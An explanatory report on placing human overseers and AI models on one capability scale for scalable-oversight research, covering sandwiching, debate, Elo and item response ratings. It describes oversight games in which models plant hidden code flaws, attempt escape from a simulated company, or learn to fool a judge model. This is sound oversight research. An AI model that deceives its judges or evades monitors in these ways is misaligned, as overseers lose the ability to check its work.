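# Measuring human overseers and AI models on a common capability scale

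## Why does research on AI oversight need a common scale for people and models?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that may outperform them on most of the skills a task requires. Most researchers use this definition, which comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). A person might question the model in a chat, read a debate between two models, or ask one model to criticise another's answer. These are still mostly laboratory methods. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

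Oversight methods are hard to test on questions where nobody can tell whether the model's answer is right, because nobody can score the overseer either. Experimenters therefore use tasks with known answers and make the overseer artificially weak. They hope that a method that helps a weakened overseer catch a present-day model's errors will also help an ordinary person catch the errors of a much stronger model. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on how the capability gap in the experiment compares with the gap between that person and the stronger model. To compare the two gaps, researchers need to measure people and models on a common scale.

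Suppose a model has read a 5,000-word story and answers a question about it. A person gets five minutes with the story, which is not enough to finish it, and then says whether the answer is right. The person is the *overseer* because they check another's work, and also a *judge* because they give a verdict. The model is the *overseen model*. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between the two, measured in some stated unit, and the *oversight curve* is the overseer's success rate plotted against that gap. If the person gives the correct verdict on 70 answers out of 100, that is one point on the curve. Giving the person ten minutes, or using a stronger model, would produce another point.

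The height of each point is easy to find by counting correct verdicts. Its horizontal position is the trouble. Five minutes describes the person, a benchmark score describes the model, and nobody can subtract one from the other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, avoided the problem by having models play both overseer and opponent, so that one kind of rating served for both sides. A person has no such rating to begin with. (The similar phrase "oversight gap" means something else in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026): the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets.)

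### Sandwiching, and other ways to make a gap

The best-known experimental design is *sandwiching*, a 2021 proposal that Bowman and colleagues were the first to test. The experimenter picks a task on which the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end.

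That first trial used answer keys in place of experts. One task had multiple-choice exam questions, and the other had questions about stories, with a five-minute limit. On the exam questions, unaided people got 57% right, the model at its best got 66%, and people chatting with the model got 75%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. On the story questions, the figures were 49% for unaided people, 67% for the model at its best, 77% for people chatting with the model, and an estimated 94% for experts.

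The design works only if the non-experts are less capable than the model, and not all of them were. Five people worked on each task, and in each group one person, working alone, beat the model's best result (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories). Bowman and colleagues dropped both from the results and said so. That is defensible in a sandwiching experiment, but the gap had the opposite sign for two of the ten participants. A gap exists between a particular person and a particular model on a particular task, not between humans and AI in general.

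Sandwiching remains in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who can neither fully specify a piece of software nor reliably check that it works, and an expert evaluator judges how closely the result matches what the user intended. But findings from different years are hard to compare. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which assistance gave human judges no overall advantage, against a model that was already highly accurate. The newer model may have been so far ahead that people had little to add. That would reconcile the two results, but without a common unit nobody can say how much the gap had widened.

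Experimenters have several other ways to make a gap. They can:

- cut the judge's time;
- recruit people who lack the relevant expertise;
- hide information from the judge, such as the text that the models are arguing about;
- use a smaller or older model as the judge;
- deny the judge tools or step-by-step reasoning that the overseen model has.

Debate studies alone have used most of these, and nothing guarantees that a judge short of time resembles a judge short of knowledge.

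Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) lacked a common scale for the people and models they compared in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had one strong model argue both sides of factual questions before people and before eight weaker models. Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Accuracy fell from 72% to 48% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B and rose from 85% to 90% for the much stronger GPT-5.2.

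An earlier study had suggested that debate helps most when the capability gap between debater and judge is moderate. The model judges roughly fit that pattern, but the human judges don't obviously fit it. Carro and colleagues describe the human gap as "presumably largest", yet people gained from debate. If they are right about the gap, the benefit disappears for small models and returns for people, whose gap is even larger. If people are in fact closer to the debater than Gemma is, on whatever ability matters here, there is no such reversal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Carro and colleagues call their own interpretation tentative.

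### Three abilities under one word

Part of the difficulty is the word "capability". Theoretical work often treats it as a single quantity. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, assigns every party a number κ (kappa) and assumes that an increasing function *f*, the same for judge and models, turns it into accuracy:

accuracy = *f*(κ)

Accuracy here means the chance of answering correctly before any discussion, so it measures the ability to *solve* the task. An overseer instead has to *judge* someone else's answer, and the model being overseen can affect the verdict through its ability to *persuade*.

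Skill at solving problems is only loosely related to skill at judging solutions. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models prove 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams and check 91 proofs of the same problems. The rank correlation between proving and overall checking was 0.21, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both and 0 would mean no relation. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, had the best proving score, 62, and scored 58 for checking. GLM-5.2 had the best checking score, 68, but scored only 36 for proving.

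Eleven models are too few to estimate such a correlation precisely, and the overall figure also combines two opposite tendencies. Better provers rejected more of the bad proofs (a correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to accept fewer of the good ones (−0.49). So whether strong solvers make strong judges depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad proof or reject a good one. In safety work, missing an error is usually worse, which favours strong solvers.

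The link between solving problems and judging answers also depends on difficulty. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), judging ability followed solving ability closely on problems of medium difficulty, but on easy problems, strong solvers of similar ability differed widely as judges. *S2J* (2025) reports that solving ability limits judging, since all the models judged about equally well when given the correct answer. It also reports that models often misjudge problems they can solve.

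The kind of task also matters. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) points out that checking a completed Sudoku is much quicker than solving one, whereas checking a matrix product offers no such shortcut. The most hopeful evidence for weak overseers comes from *Hard2Verify* (2025), where three models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems and labelled steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. The two rates aren't quite comparable, though, because random guessing would label about half the steps correctly but would not produce correct steps at anything like that rate.

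A model can also persuade people of something false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with an assistant for up to five minutes about each of five reasoning questions. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and some always for the wrong one. When people got no feedback on their answers, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

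Model judges have a similar weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that 14 judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often on average when a plausible explanation came with them. Deliberate attempts at persuasion misled the judges no more than a plain justification did.

How easily a judge is persuaded also depends on who is arguing. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a judge's persuadability only relative to a given pair of advocates. Engels and colleagues similarly give each model two ratings, one for overseeing and one for working against the overseer. A single capability number for each party may still be a good enough approximation, but researchers have to show this for the task they are studying.

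### What kind of number a gap needs

Even for one ability, not every score can serve as the horizontal axis of a curve. Finishing places in a race form a *ranking scale*, which gives the order of the runners but not the distances between them. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an *interval scale*. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. Weight is a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero, so one object can be twice as heavy as another.

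A capability gap is a difference, so measuring it requires at least an interval scale. The κ described above provides only a ranking. Since *f* can be any increasing function, κ can be stretched in some places and squeezed in others without changing the predictions, as long as *f* is adjusted to match. A ranking is enough to state that the judge is weaker than the models, but it can't supply the axis for a capability gap, because rescaling κ could give the curve almost any falling shape.

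Percentage correct looks more solid, but its steps are uneven in an obvious sense. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 94% to 99% removes five sixths of them. A common remedy is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Chance of success | Successes per failure | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
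| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.9 |

Each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Chances below 50% have negative values, so 27% comes out at about −1.

The model's position between unaided people and experts depends on whether scores are expressed as percentages or log-odds. On the timed stories, unaided people scored 49%, the model 67% and experts 94%, which puts the model two fifths of the way from unaided people to experts. In log-odds, the scores are −0.06, 0.70 and 2.67, and the model is little more than a quarter of the way up. Log-odds aren't automatically the right scale either. Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by equal factors, but they represent equal amounts of ability only if a particular account of how ability and difficulty produce success is correct. A four-option test adds the complication that pure guessing earns 25%.

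Putting two scores through the same formula does not make them comparable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, rewarding them when a judge model approved their answers, and measured how soon they learned to get wrong answers accepted. Wang calculated the gap between the judge and the trained model by converting their scores to log-odds and subtracting, although the scores measured different skills. The judge's score was the probability that it rated a random correct solution above a random wrong one, while the trained model's score was its accuracy at solving problems. For one pair, these were 0.844 and 0.33, which gave a gap of 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40 in the judge's favour.

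A judge with no skill scores 0.5 on the judging measure, while a solver with no skill scores close to 0 on the solving measure, so a gap of zero between the two scores doesn't mean that the judge and the solver are equally capable. In another of Wang's pairs, the judge solved 58.5% of the test problems and the trained model solved 61%, so they were about level at solving (a gap of −0.10). Replacing the judge's solving score with its judging score, 0.702, changes the gap to +0.41, a clear lead for the judge.

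If the capability gap determines how soon a trained model learns to fool its judge, a judge with a bigger lead should take longer to fool. In the two comparisons that Wang specified in advance, the judge with the bigger lead was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. Wang's 12 pairs were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own quality. A gap computed this way may also not measure the difference in capability that matters for fooling a judge.

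Three questions remain. The first is which unit to use to score a person, a person in a hurry and a model. The candidates are ratings on the oversight task itself, scores on shared questions, general benchmark ratings, and human working time. The second is how much of an oversight curve's shape comes from the overseer and how much from the unit on the axis. The third is what would have to be true before a point from one study could be placed on another study's curve, when the two studies created their capability gaps in different ways.

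## How does a rating on the oversight task itself work?

The most direct way to put an overseer and an overseen model on one scale is to have them compete many times and count who wins. The overseer wins by giving a correct verdict or catching a deception, depending on the task. A *task-specific rating* uses only those results to give each player a number. The usual method is the one Arpad Elo devised to rate chess players who had never played each other.

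### From win rates to ratings

Suppose a judge has the rating *J* and the model it judges has the rating *M*. Elo's formula gives the chance *p* that the judge wins:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*M* − *J*) / 400))

Only the difference between the two ratings matters.

| Judge's lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The 400 is a convention. According to the course notes for the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the US Chess Federation already used classes of players 200 points wide. Elo chose the constant so that a player would score about 75% against someone one class lower.

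Solving the formula for the rating difference gives

*J* − *M* = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 173.7 × log-odds of *p*

so a rating gap is just the log-odds of winning in smaller units, with 173.7 points to each unit of log-odds.

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Each player has a positive strength, and a judge of strength *s* beats a model of strength *t* with probability *s* / (*s* + *t*). Setting *s* = 10^(*J*/400) and *t* = 10^(*M*/400) makes the two formulas equivalent, so a 400-point lead means ten times the strength.

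Both versions rest on the assumption that two players can be compared by dividing their odds against an average opponent. If one player beats that opponent with odds of 4 to 1 and another does so with odds of 2 to 1, the first should beat the second with odds of 4/2, or 2 to 1. The University at Buffalo notes derive the Elo formula from this rule and show that the rule meets some common-sense conditions, such as equal players splitting their games. Other rules, including one based on the normal curve, meet the same conditions, so the Elo formula is a reasonable guess about how contests work, but it may be wrong for a particular task.

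An invented example shows how to derive ratings from results. Judges A and B each check 100 answers from models X and Y. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, with the share predicted from the fitted ratings in brackets.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 75% (73%) | 60% (62%) |
| Judge B | 50% (52%) | 40% (38%) |

Judge A's 75% against X corresponds to a lead of 191 points, and the 60% against Y to a lead of 70, which puts Y about 120 points above X. Judge B is level with X, so B should be about 120 points below Y and win 33% of the time, but B won 40%. No set of four ratings reproduces all four results exactly, so a program finds the set that makes the observed results most probable. With X fixed at 0, the ratings are 11 for B, 94 for Y and 176 for A. The predicted win rates are each off by less than two percentage points, which is well within chance for 100 games.

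Fixing X at 0 was arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave every prediction as it was.

### How many games a rating needs

A win rate from *n* games has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). A small change in the win rate moves the rating gap by 173.7 / (*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the sampling error of the gap in points:

standard error = 173.7 / √(*n* *p* (1 − *p*))

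| Games | Win rate 50% | Win rate 75% | Win rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 57 | 82 |
| 100 | 35 | 40 | 58 |
| 400 | 17 | 20 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 13 | 18 |

If a judge wins 50 of 100 games, the 95% range for the rating gap is about 68 points either way, which corresponds to a true win rate between 40% and 60%. Halving the error takes four times as many games. Lopsided matches give less precise estimates, and a judge who wins all 100 games has no finite rating, because any large enough lead would fit the results.

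In a full tournament, each player meets many opponents, whose ratings are uncertain too. Researchers then usually estimate the error in a player's rating by *bootstrapping*: they resample the results at random many times, refit the ratings each time and measure how much the ratings vary.

The formula also assumes that games are independent, but oversight experiments often reuse questions. Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four datasets for their debate experiments. If a judge sees the same 20 questions argued by 13 different debaters, the formula counts 260 games and gives an error of about 22 points for an even match. But adding debaters won't reveal whether those 20 questions happen to suit the judge. Treating them as only 20 games would give an error of 78 points. The real uncertainty about how the judge would do on new questions lies between the two.

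### One rating per role

The largest part of Engels and colleagues' work is based on tables like the one above. In experiments from early 2025, they had each of 14 language models play as overseer against each of the 14 as the overseen model. They fitted each model's two ratings separately for each game. Even the strongest of the 14, a version of GPT-4o, is far behind current models.

They used four games:

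- **Mafia:** five villagers discuss and vote to identify the one hidden opponent among them.
- **Debate:** the overseen model argues both sides of a question over three rounds, and a judge picks an answer.
- **Backdoor Code:** the overseen model plants a hidden flaw in a program, and the overseer says whether the program is clean.
- **Wargames:** in a simulated AI company, the overseen model tries to escape and a monitor tries to contain it, with a third model as referee.

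Engels and colleagues plotted both ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, to see who benefits as models improve. Each slope is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general rating. They describe the slopes as follows.

| Game | Overseer's rating | Overseen model's rating | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises more slowly | Overseer |
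| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Rises more slowly | Rises, from a lower start | Overseen model |
| Wargames | Rises | Rises more slowly, with more scatter | Overseer |

So in three of the four games, when both sides' general capability improves by the same amount, the overseer benefits more. The worrying exception is Backdoor Code, where overseers were ahead but their lead shrank as models improved. Engels and colleagues warn that a future model could be better at planting flaws than at finding them.

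The details of Backdoor Code weaken that warning. Models often failed to produce a working flaw in five attempts and so lost the game before the overseer had anything to judge. Stronger models produced working flaws more often, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape detection. The steep slope therefore reflects programming ability more than skill at deception, and some of the overseers' high rating comes from games they won by default.

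In debate, the same overseen model argues for both the right answer and the wrong one. If a stronger model gets better at both, the gains may cancel out and leave its rating flat. A flat rating is good for debate as a method, since the judge is no worse off, but stronger models may still be better at arguing for falsehoods.

The slopes also feed into calculations about chains of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model than the last.

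### What the ratings can't show

A judge may be rated 100 points above a debater because the rules favour judges rather than because the judge is more capable.

Engels and colleagues give an example of this in a toy game. Two players take turns counting upwards, each saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. Models strong enough to play perfectly had systematically higher ratings as first player than as second. Two perfect players are equally good, so the gap between their ratings comes entirely from who starts.

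The same thing can happen in an oversight game. If a rule change, such as a second look at the evidence, is worth 100 points to every judge, the results look exactly as they would if every judge had become 100 points better. In chess, players take turns with white and black, so statisticians can estimate the advantage of moving first and remove it. Swapping roles doesn't work here because deceiving and catching deception are different skills. A model that does better as overseer may be better at overseeing or may just have the easier job.

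The difference between a judge's rating and a debater's rating predicts who will win under those rules, but it doesn't measure a capability gap in any wider sense. Comparisons within a role are more reliable. If judge A is rated 100 points above judge B after both faced the same opponents under the same rules, A was the better judge of those opponents. Even then, the rating depends on the whole set-up. In Mafia, it describes a team of five villagers against one opponent, and Engels and colleagues note that changing the number of players or adding roles could change the slopes of the oversight curves.

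Ratings also don't carry over from one game to another. It is easy to give them a common zero. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which rates agents on single-player tasks by simulating contests between them, subtracts the rating of an agent that acts at random, so every rating means "points above random play". Points still aren't equivalent across games, because luck changes how far apart the players are. If two players are 400 points apart, the better one wins 91% of games. If a coin toss decided half of those games instead, the better player would win 70%, and the gap would fall to about 150 points although neither player had changed.

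Sports show how large the effect can be. According to the University at Buffalo notes, chess has 11 steps of 200 points between an adult beginner and the world champion, while all of American professional football spans about two. The notes' author had a chess rating of 2372 when the Buffalo Bills were rated 1704, and points out that the higher rating doesn't put a chess player above the football team.

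A rating scale can drift even within one game. By 2024, the International Chess Federation's ratings had become poor predictors of results, mostly among players rated below 2000. The federation responded by compressing the range from 1000 to 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000. A player rated 1000 moved to 1400 and one rated 1500 moved to 1700, so the gap between them shrank from 500 points to 300. A table of AI judges could drift in the same way if researchers keep adding new models and people over several years, and any such table has far fewer games to work with than chess does.

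A more basic failure occurs when results are *non-transitive*, meaning they form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. All three players have the same record, so their fitted ratings are equal and predict 50% for every match. More games would make the ratings more precise but wouldn't improve the predictions.

Where judges only play debaters, nobody can complete a circle of this kind, but an equivalent problem arises when judges have different blind spots:

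| | Debater X | Debater Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 40% |
| Judge B | 40% | 80% |

Here the two judges get equal ratings, as do the two debaters, so the model predicts 60% for every pairing. An organisation relying on that 60% would badly misjudge how safe it was to give debater Y's work to judge A. This is a realistic worry because a judge's persuadability varies with the advocate. The organisation can check for the problem by printing the predicted win rates next to the observed ones, as in the first example. If the differences are larger than sampling error can explain, one number per player isn't enough.

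### Putting people in the table

Before Engels and colleagues' work, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used Elo ratings in an oversight study with human judges, though they did not rate the people. Their early 2024 paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, rated 20 AI debaters. They made the debaters from four language models by varying how many draft arguments a model wrote and how it selected or revised them. The debaters argued about short stories that the judge could not read.

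The study used a Swiss tournament, in which debaters with similar records meet. This took 40 pairings, compared with the 190 needed for every debater to play every other. GPT-4-Turbo decided the winner of each debate. The study then chose the ratings that minimised the squared error between predicted and observed win rates, with plain Claude 2.1 set at zero.

These ratings measure something different from those of Engels and colleagues. The debaters competed against each other and the judge decided who won, so the judge had no rating to compare with theirs. A high rating meant that a debater was persuasive *to that judge*. When Khan and colleagues had other models judge the same matches, some debaters changed places in the ranking, and the ratings covered a wider range under stronger judges. In another small tournament, debaters told to write longer arguments got higher ratings when the judge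 was GPT-4-Turbo, which is biased toward longer arguments even when they are no better. Khan and colleagues therefore set strict word limits in the main experiments.

The ratings agree almost perfectly with those from a second method, TrueSkill (correlations of about 0.99). This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is little help in judging whether one number is enough to describe a player's skill, because TrueSkill also gives each player a single skill level.

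People then judged debates by some of these models. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts, in debates and in a comparison format where a single model argues for one answer. The debater was a version of GPT-4-Turbo rated 141. A further experiment, with 519 verdicts, used versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 rated 79 and −60. Both did worse with people than the GPT-4-Turbo version, as expected from their ratings. But their results were very similar to each other, even though their ratings were 139 points apart, more than twice the distance between the top two. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models differ in what persuades them. The experiments used different questions, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a direct reason not to assume that a debater's rating from model judges also holds for people.

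Researchers can rate a person as one more judge, because the formula doesn't require judges to be machines. The person gets a row in the table and gives verdicts on several models that already have ratings, and the program fits the person's rating along with everyone else's.

For example, Khan and colleagues found that against the strongest debater, people chose the right answer 88% of the time and the best model judge 76%. Under Elo's formula, people would be rated about 146 points higher than the model judge. The test had only 47 questions, so the sampling error in the model judge's rating alone is about 59 points.

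The 146-point lead does not account for guessing. A judge choosing between two answers gets half of them right by guessing, while Elo's formula lets a very weak player's win rate fall towards zero. One correction counts only success beyond guessing, which turns 88% into 76% and 76% into 52%, and raises the lead to about 186 points. Because the same verdicts can produce either figure, a study that reports ratings for a two-answer task has to state which calculation it used.

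The same person at two time limits can enter the table as two players, say "Maria with five minutes" and "Maria with ten minutes". This is useful because the difference between their ratings measures how much the extra five minutes help, in the same points used to compare the model judges.

If the extra time is worth 100 points, enough to lift a 50% win rate to 64%, an experimenter needs about 200 verdicts under each of the two time limits to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 50-point effect takes nearly 800 under each limit. These figures are for tasks where a lucky guess is rarely right. They nearly triple for tasks with two possible answers when the correction for guessing is applied.

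One person can hardly supply 400 verdicts. Someone who has judged a question about a story can't judge it afresh under a second time limit, so the two limits need different questions, assigned at random. After filtering, Khan and colleagues had 200 usable questions for all their experiments with people. They collected 6,476 verdicts in over a thousand hours of work, or at least nine minutes each, and at that pace 400 verdicts take about 60 hours. People may also improve with practice, but the formula assumes that a player's skill is constant. Partly for this reason, Khan and colleagues trained their judges first and gave them no feedback afterwards.

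The practical solution is to pool verdicts from many people and rate "people with five minutes" as a single player. This gives the group's average, which is often what researchers want from an oversight study, but it hides differences between individuals. If the sample includes a few very good judges, the group's rating may not match the ability of anyone in it.

Even with pooling, an experimenter still needs to check that people and model judges find the same models hard to judge. If not, a person's rating depends on which models that person judged. The experimenter could spread 200 verdicts over four models and compare the person's results across them. With 50 verdicts per model, each result would have an error of about 49 points, and the difference between two results would have an error of about 69. The gap between Khan and colleagues' two weaker debaters, which seemed to disappear when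 people judged them, was 139 points. A mismatch of that size would be barely detectable.

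## Can people and models be scored on the same questions?

A task-specific rating requires the overseer and the overseen model to interact, but a researcher can compare a person and a model without any interaction by giving both the same test questions. Percentages correct are a poor basis for the comparison, because 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 80% on an easy one. *Item response models* account for this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Examiners developed these models for human tests, and AI researchers have since adopted them.

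### How an item response model works

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted a common version to the answers of up to 192 language models. It gives the chance *p* that a test-taker with ability θ (theta) gets a question right:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The question's *difficulty*, *b*, is the ability at which the chance of success, *p*, is 50%. Its *discrimination*, *a*, sets how sharply *p* rises with ability. The graph of *p* against ability is an S-shaped *logistic curve*, close to 0 for test-takers far below the question's difficulty and close to 1 for those far above it. A test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if the discrimination is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2.

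Ability and difficulty share a scale because only the difference between them enters the formula. If every discrimination is 1, the formula is the same as Elo's, with a question in place of the opponent, and one unit equals 173.7 Elo points. The zero point is again arbitrary. The size of the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged.

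Suppose four questions have difficulties fixed at −1, 0, 1 and 2, based on earlier test-takers' answers, and each has a discrimination of 1. Two people and two models then answer them.

| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −0.9 |
| Ben | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Model P | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
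| Model Q | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 1.9 |

The estimate is the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. In this simple case, it is the ability at which the four chances of success add up to the number of right answers. Ben's estimate is 0.5, because at that ability his chances are 82%, 62%, 38% and 18%, which add up to 2.

Ben and Model P tie because each got two questions right. If the third question had a discrimination of 2, a right answer to it would count double. With their answers unchanged, Ben's estimate would drop to 0.4 and Model P's would rise to 1.1.

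Four questions are far too few in practice. Ben's estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 units, and even the gap of 2.8 between Ann and Model Q could be due to chance. A hundred questions with the same mix of difficulties would cut that standard error to about 0.2.

Estimating the questions' properties takes many test-takers. Human tests often have thousands, but AI evaluations have many questions and few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. On two benchmarks, those questions kept 28% and 38% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme values raised the figures to 68% and 76%. An oversight study with 20 people and a dozen models would probably have to take its difficulty estimates from elsewhere, or assume that all questions discriminate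 equally. The second option has a drawback, because discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined.

### Linking two studies

Once the difficulty of each question is known, test-takers don't all have to answer the same ones. Researchers can also combine separate studies, provided that the studies have something in common.

Suppose one study tests people and sets its zero at the average person, while another tests models and sets its zero at the average model. Two questions appear in both studies. Their difficulties are 0.2 and 1.4 in the first study, and −1.1 and 0.1 in the second. Both questions are 1.3 units lower in the second study, so adding 1.3 to every difficulty and ability in that study puts them on the first study's scale. A model with an ability of 0.5 in the second study is then at 1.8, which is 1.8 units above the average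 person. If the two studies also use units of different sizes, the researcher has to estimate a scaling factor as well as a shift.

Common test-takers can also link two scales. If one model takes both tests and scores 0.9 on the first scale and −0.4 on the second, the shift is again 1.3. A fixed version of a model works better for this than a person because it can take any number of tests without tiring or learning from them.

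In practice, the common questions will suggest somewhat different shifts, and the researcher has to average them. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over 20 common questions has a standard error of about 0.2. Averaging reduces random error, but not a bias that all the questions share. If all 20 test vocabulary and models happen to be especially good at vocabulary, the link will be wrong even though its standard error is small.

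### Models in programming contests

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, rates people and problems on one scale. Contestants have Elo-style ratings. After each contest, the site gives each problem a rating, chosen so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. Three groups used this scale in 2025 to place language models among human contestants.

Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, submitted models' programs to the site itself, using problems from 54 recent contests. They then worked out where each model would have finished. If the model took place *m* in a contest with people rated *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, its rating *r* is the solution of

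*m* = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((*r* − *r*ᵢ) / 400))

Each term is the chance that a given person beats the model, so the sum is the number of people expected to finish ahead. Against four people rated 1200, 1400, 1600 and 1800, a player rated 1500 should finish behind two. (Strictly, that would be third place, but one place hardly matters in a large contest.)

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) also started from the model's rank among the contestants, in 12 simulated contests for top-division players. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the problems' official ratings rather than the other contestants' results. Its method is an item response model in which all problems have the same discrimination and people have already set the difficulties.

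| | Quan and colleagues | OpenAI | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the rating | Place among contestants | Place among contestants | Ratings of problems solved and failed |
| Attempts per problem | Up to 8 | Up to 10 | 1 in the main results |
| Treatment of speed | All answers assumed to arrive in the first minute | Typical score of people who solved the problem after as many failures | Ignored |
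| Best model | o1-mini, 1578 | o3, 2724 | o4-mini-high, 2116 |

Newer models have surpassed all three scores, but the scores still show how much a rating depends on the rules. Zheng and colleagues rated one version of o4-mini at 1793 with a single attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. They also estimate that assuming instant typing adds 200 to 300 points. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with multiple attempts and the use of a terminal. Anyone who reports the gap between a person's Codeforces rating and a model's therefore also has to report what the model was allowed to do. For example, o3's rating of 2724 measures the model combined with a procedure that generated over a thousand candidate programs per problem and chose which to submit.

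### Quiz players and models on one scale

Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026), in *AUDITA*, fitted people and models together, whereas Codeforces difficulties come from people alone. They collected 9,690 questions about audio clips, such as who composed a piece or which film a theme comes from. They recruited people from online quiz communities and tested 18 models, most of them small and open.

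With open answers, people got 32% right and the models averaged 9%. On the fitted scale, people scored about 0.05 and the average model about −2.9. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored −1.66, about 1.7 units below the people. An oversight curve requires this kind of measurement, a gap between a group of people and a particular model in a unit that applies to both.

The number is less reliable than it looks. People gave only 1,517 answers, so fewer than one question in six can have had a human answer. Difficulty estimates for the rest are based entirely on models' answers. Participants could also choose categories that suited their expertise, while models answered questions in every category. An item response model corrects for easy questions, but not for people choosing topics where they are unusually strong. Kabir and colleagues also give two figures for people's multiple-choice accuracy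 on environmental sounds, 86.7% and 35.7%, so the results for at least that category are hard to interpret.

On the multiple-choice questions, people scored 60%, while models averaged 16%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Kabir and colleagues attribute the models' below-chance score to a consistent preference for plausible wrong options. This is another problem for a common scale, because a wrong option that models tend to choose doesn't necessarily make a question equally hard for people.

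### When people and models find different things hard

The main objection to scoring people and models on the same questions is that a question can be hard for people and easy for models. An item response model gives each question one difficulty, *b*, for everybody, so no single value of *b* is right for such a question.

In OpenAI's results for o3, only 1 of the model's 1,162 candidate programs was correct on a problem rated 2000, while 690 of 1,162 were correct on a problem rated 2900. By the Elo formula, players with those success rates on those problems would be rated about 770 and 2970. These two problems are extremes, and people have unusual strengths and weaknesses too, but Zheng and colleagues found that models' ratings varied more than people's from one type of problem to another. Their best model scored 2495 on problems about segment trees, a standard data structure, and around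 1500 on interactive problems, where the program has to exchange messages with the judging system.

Compared with a person rated 2100 on both types of problem, that model is about 400 points ahead on segment trees and 600 behind on interactive problems. A test-writer could produce almost any gap in between by changing the mix of problems. The horizontal position of each point on an oversight curve would therefore partly reflect which problems the test-writer happened to include.

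The scale also depends on who took the test. If most test-takers are models, the fit will assign high difficulty to questions that models fail, and a person who finds those questions easy will get a higher score as a result. Test-writers may also react to the test-takers. Over a few rounds of recent contests, the rating of o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points, though the models hadn't changed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that contest organisers may have begun choosing problems that defeat language models, to make cheating harder.

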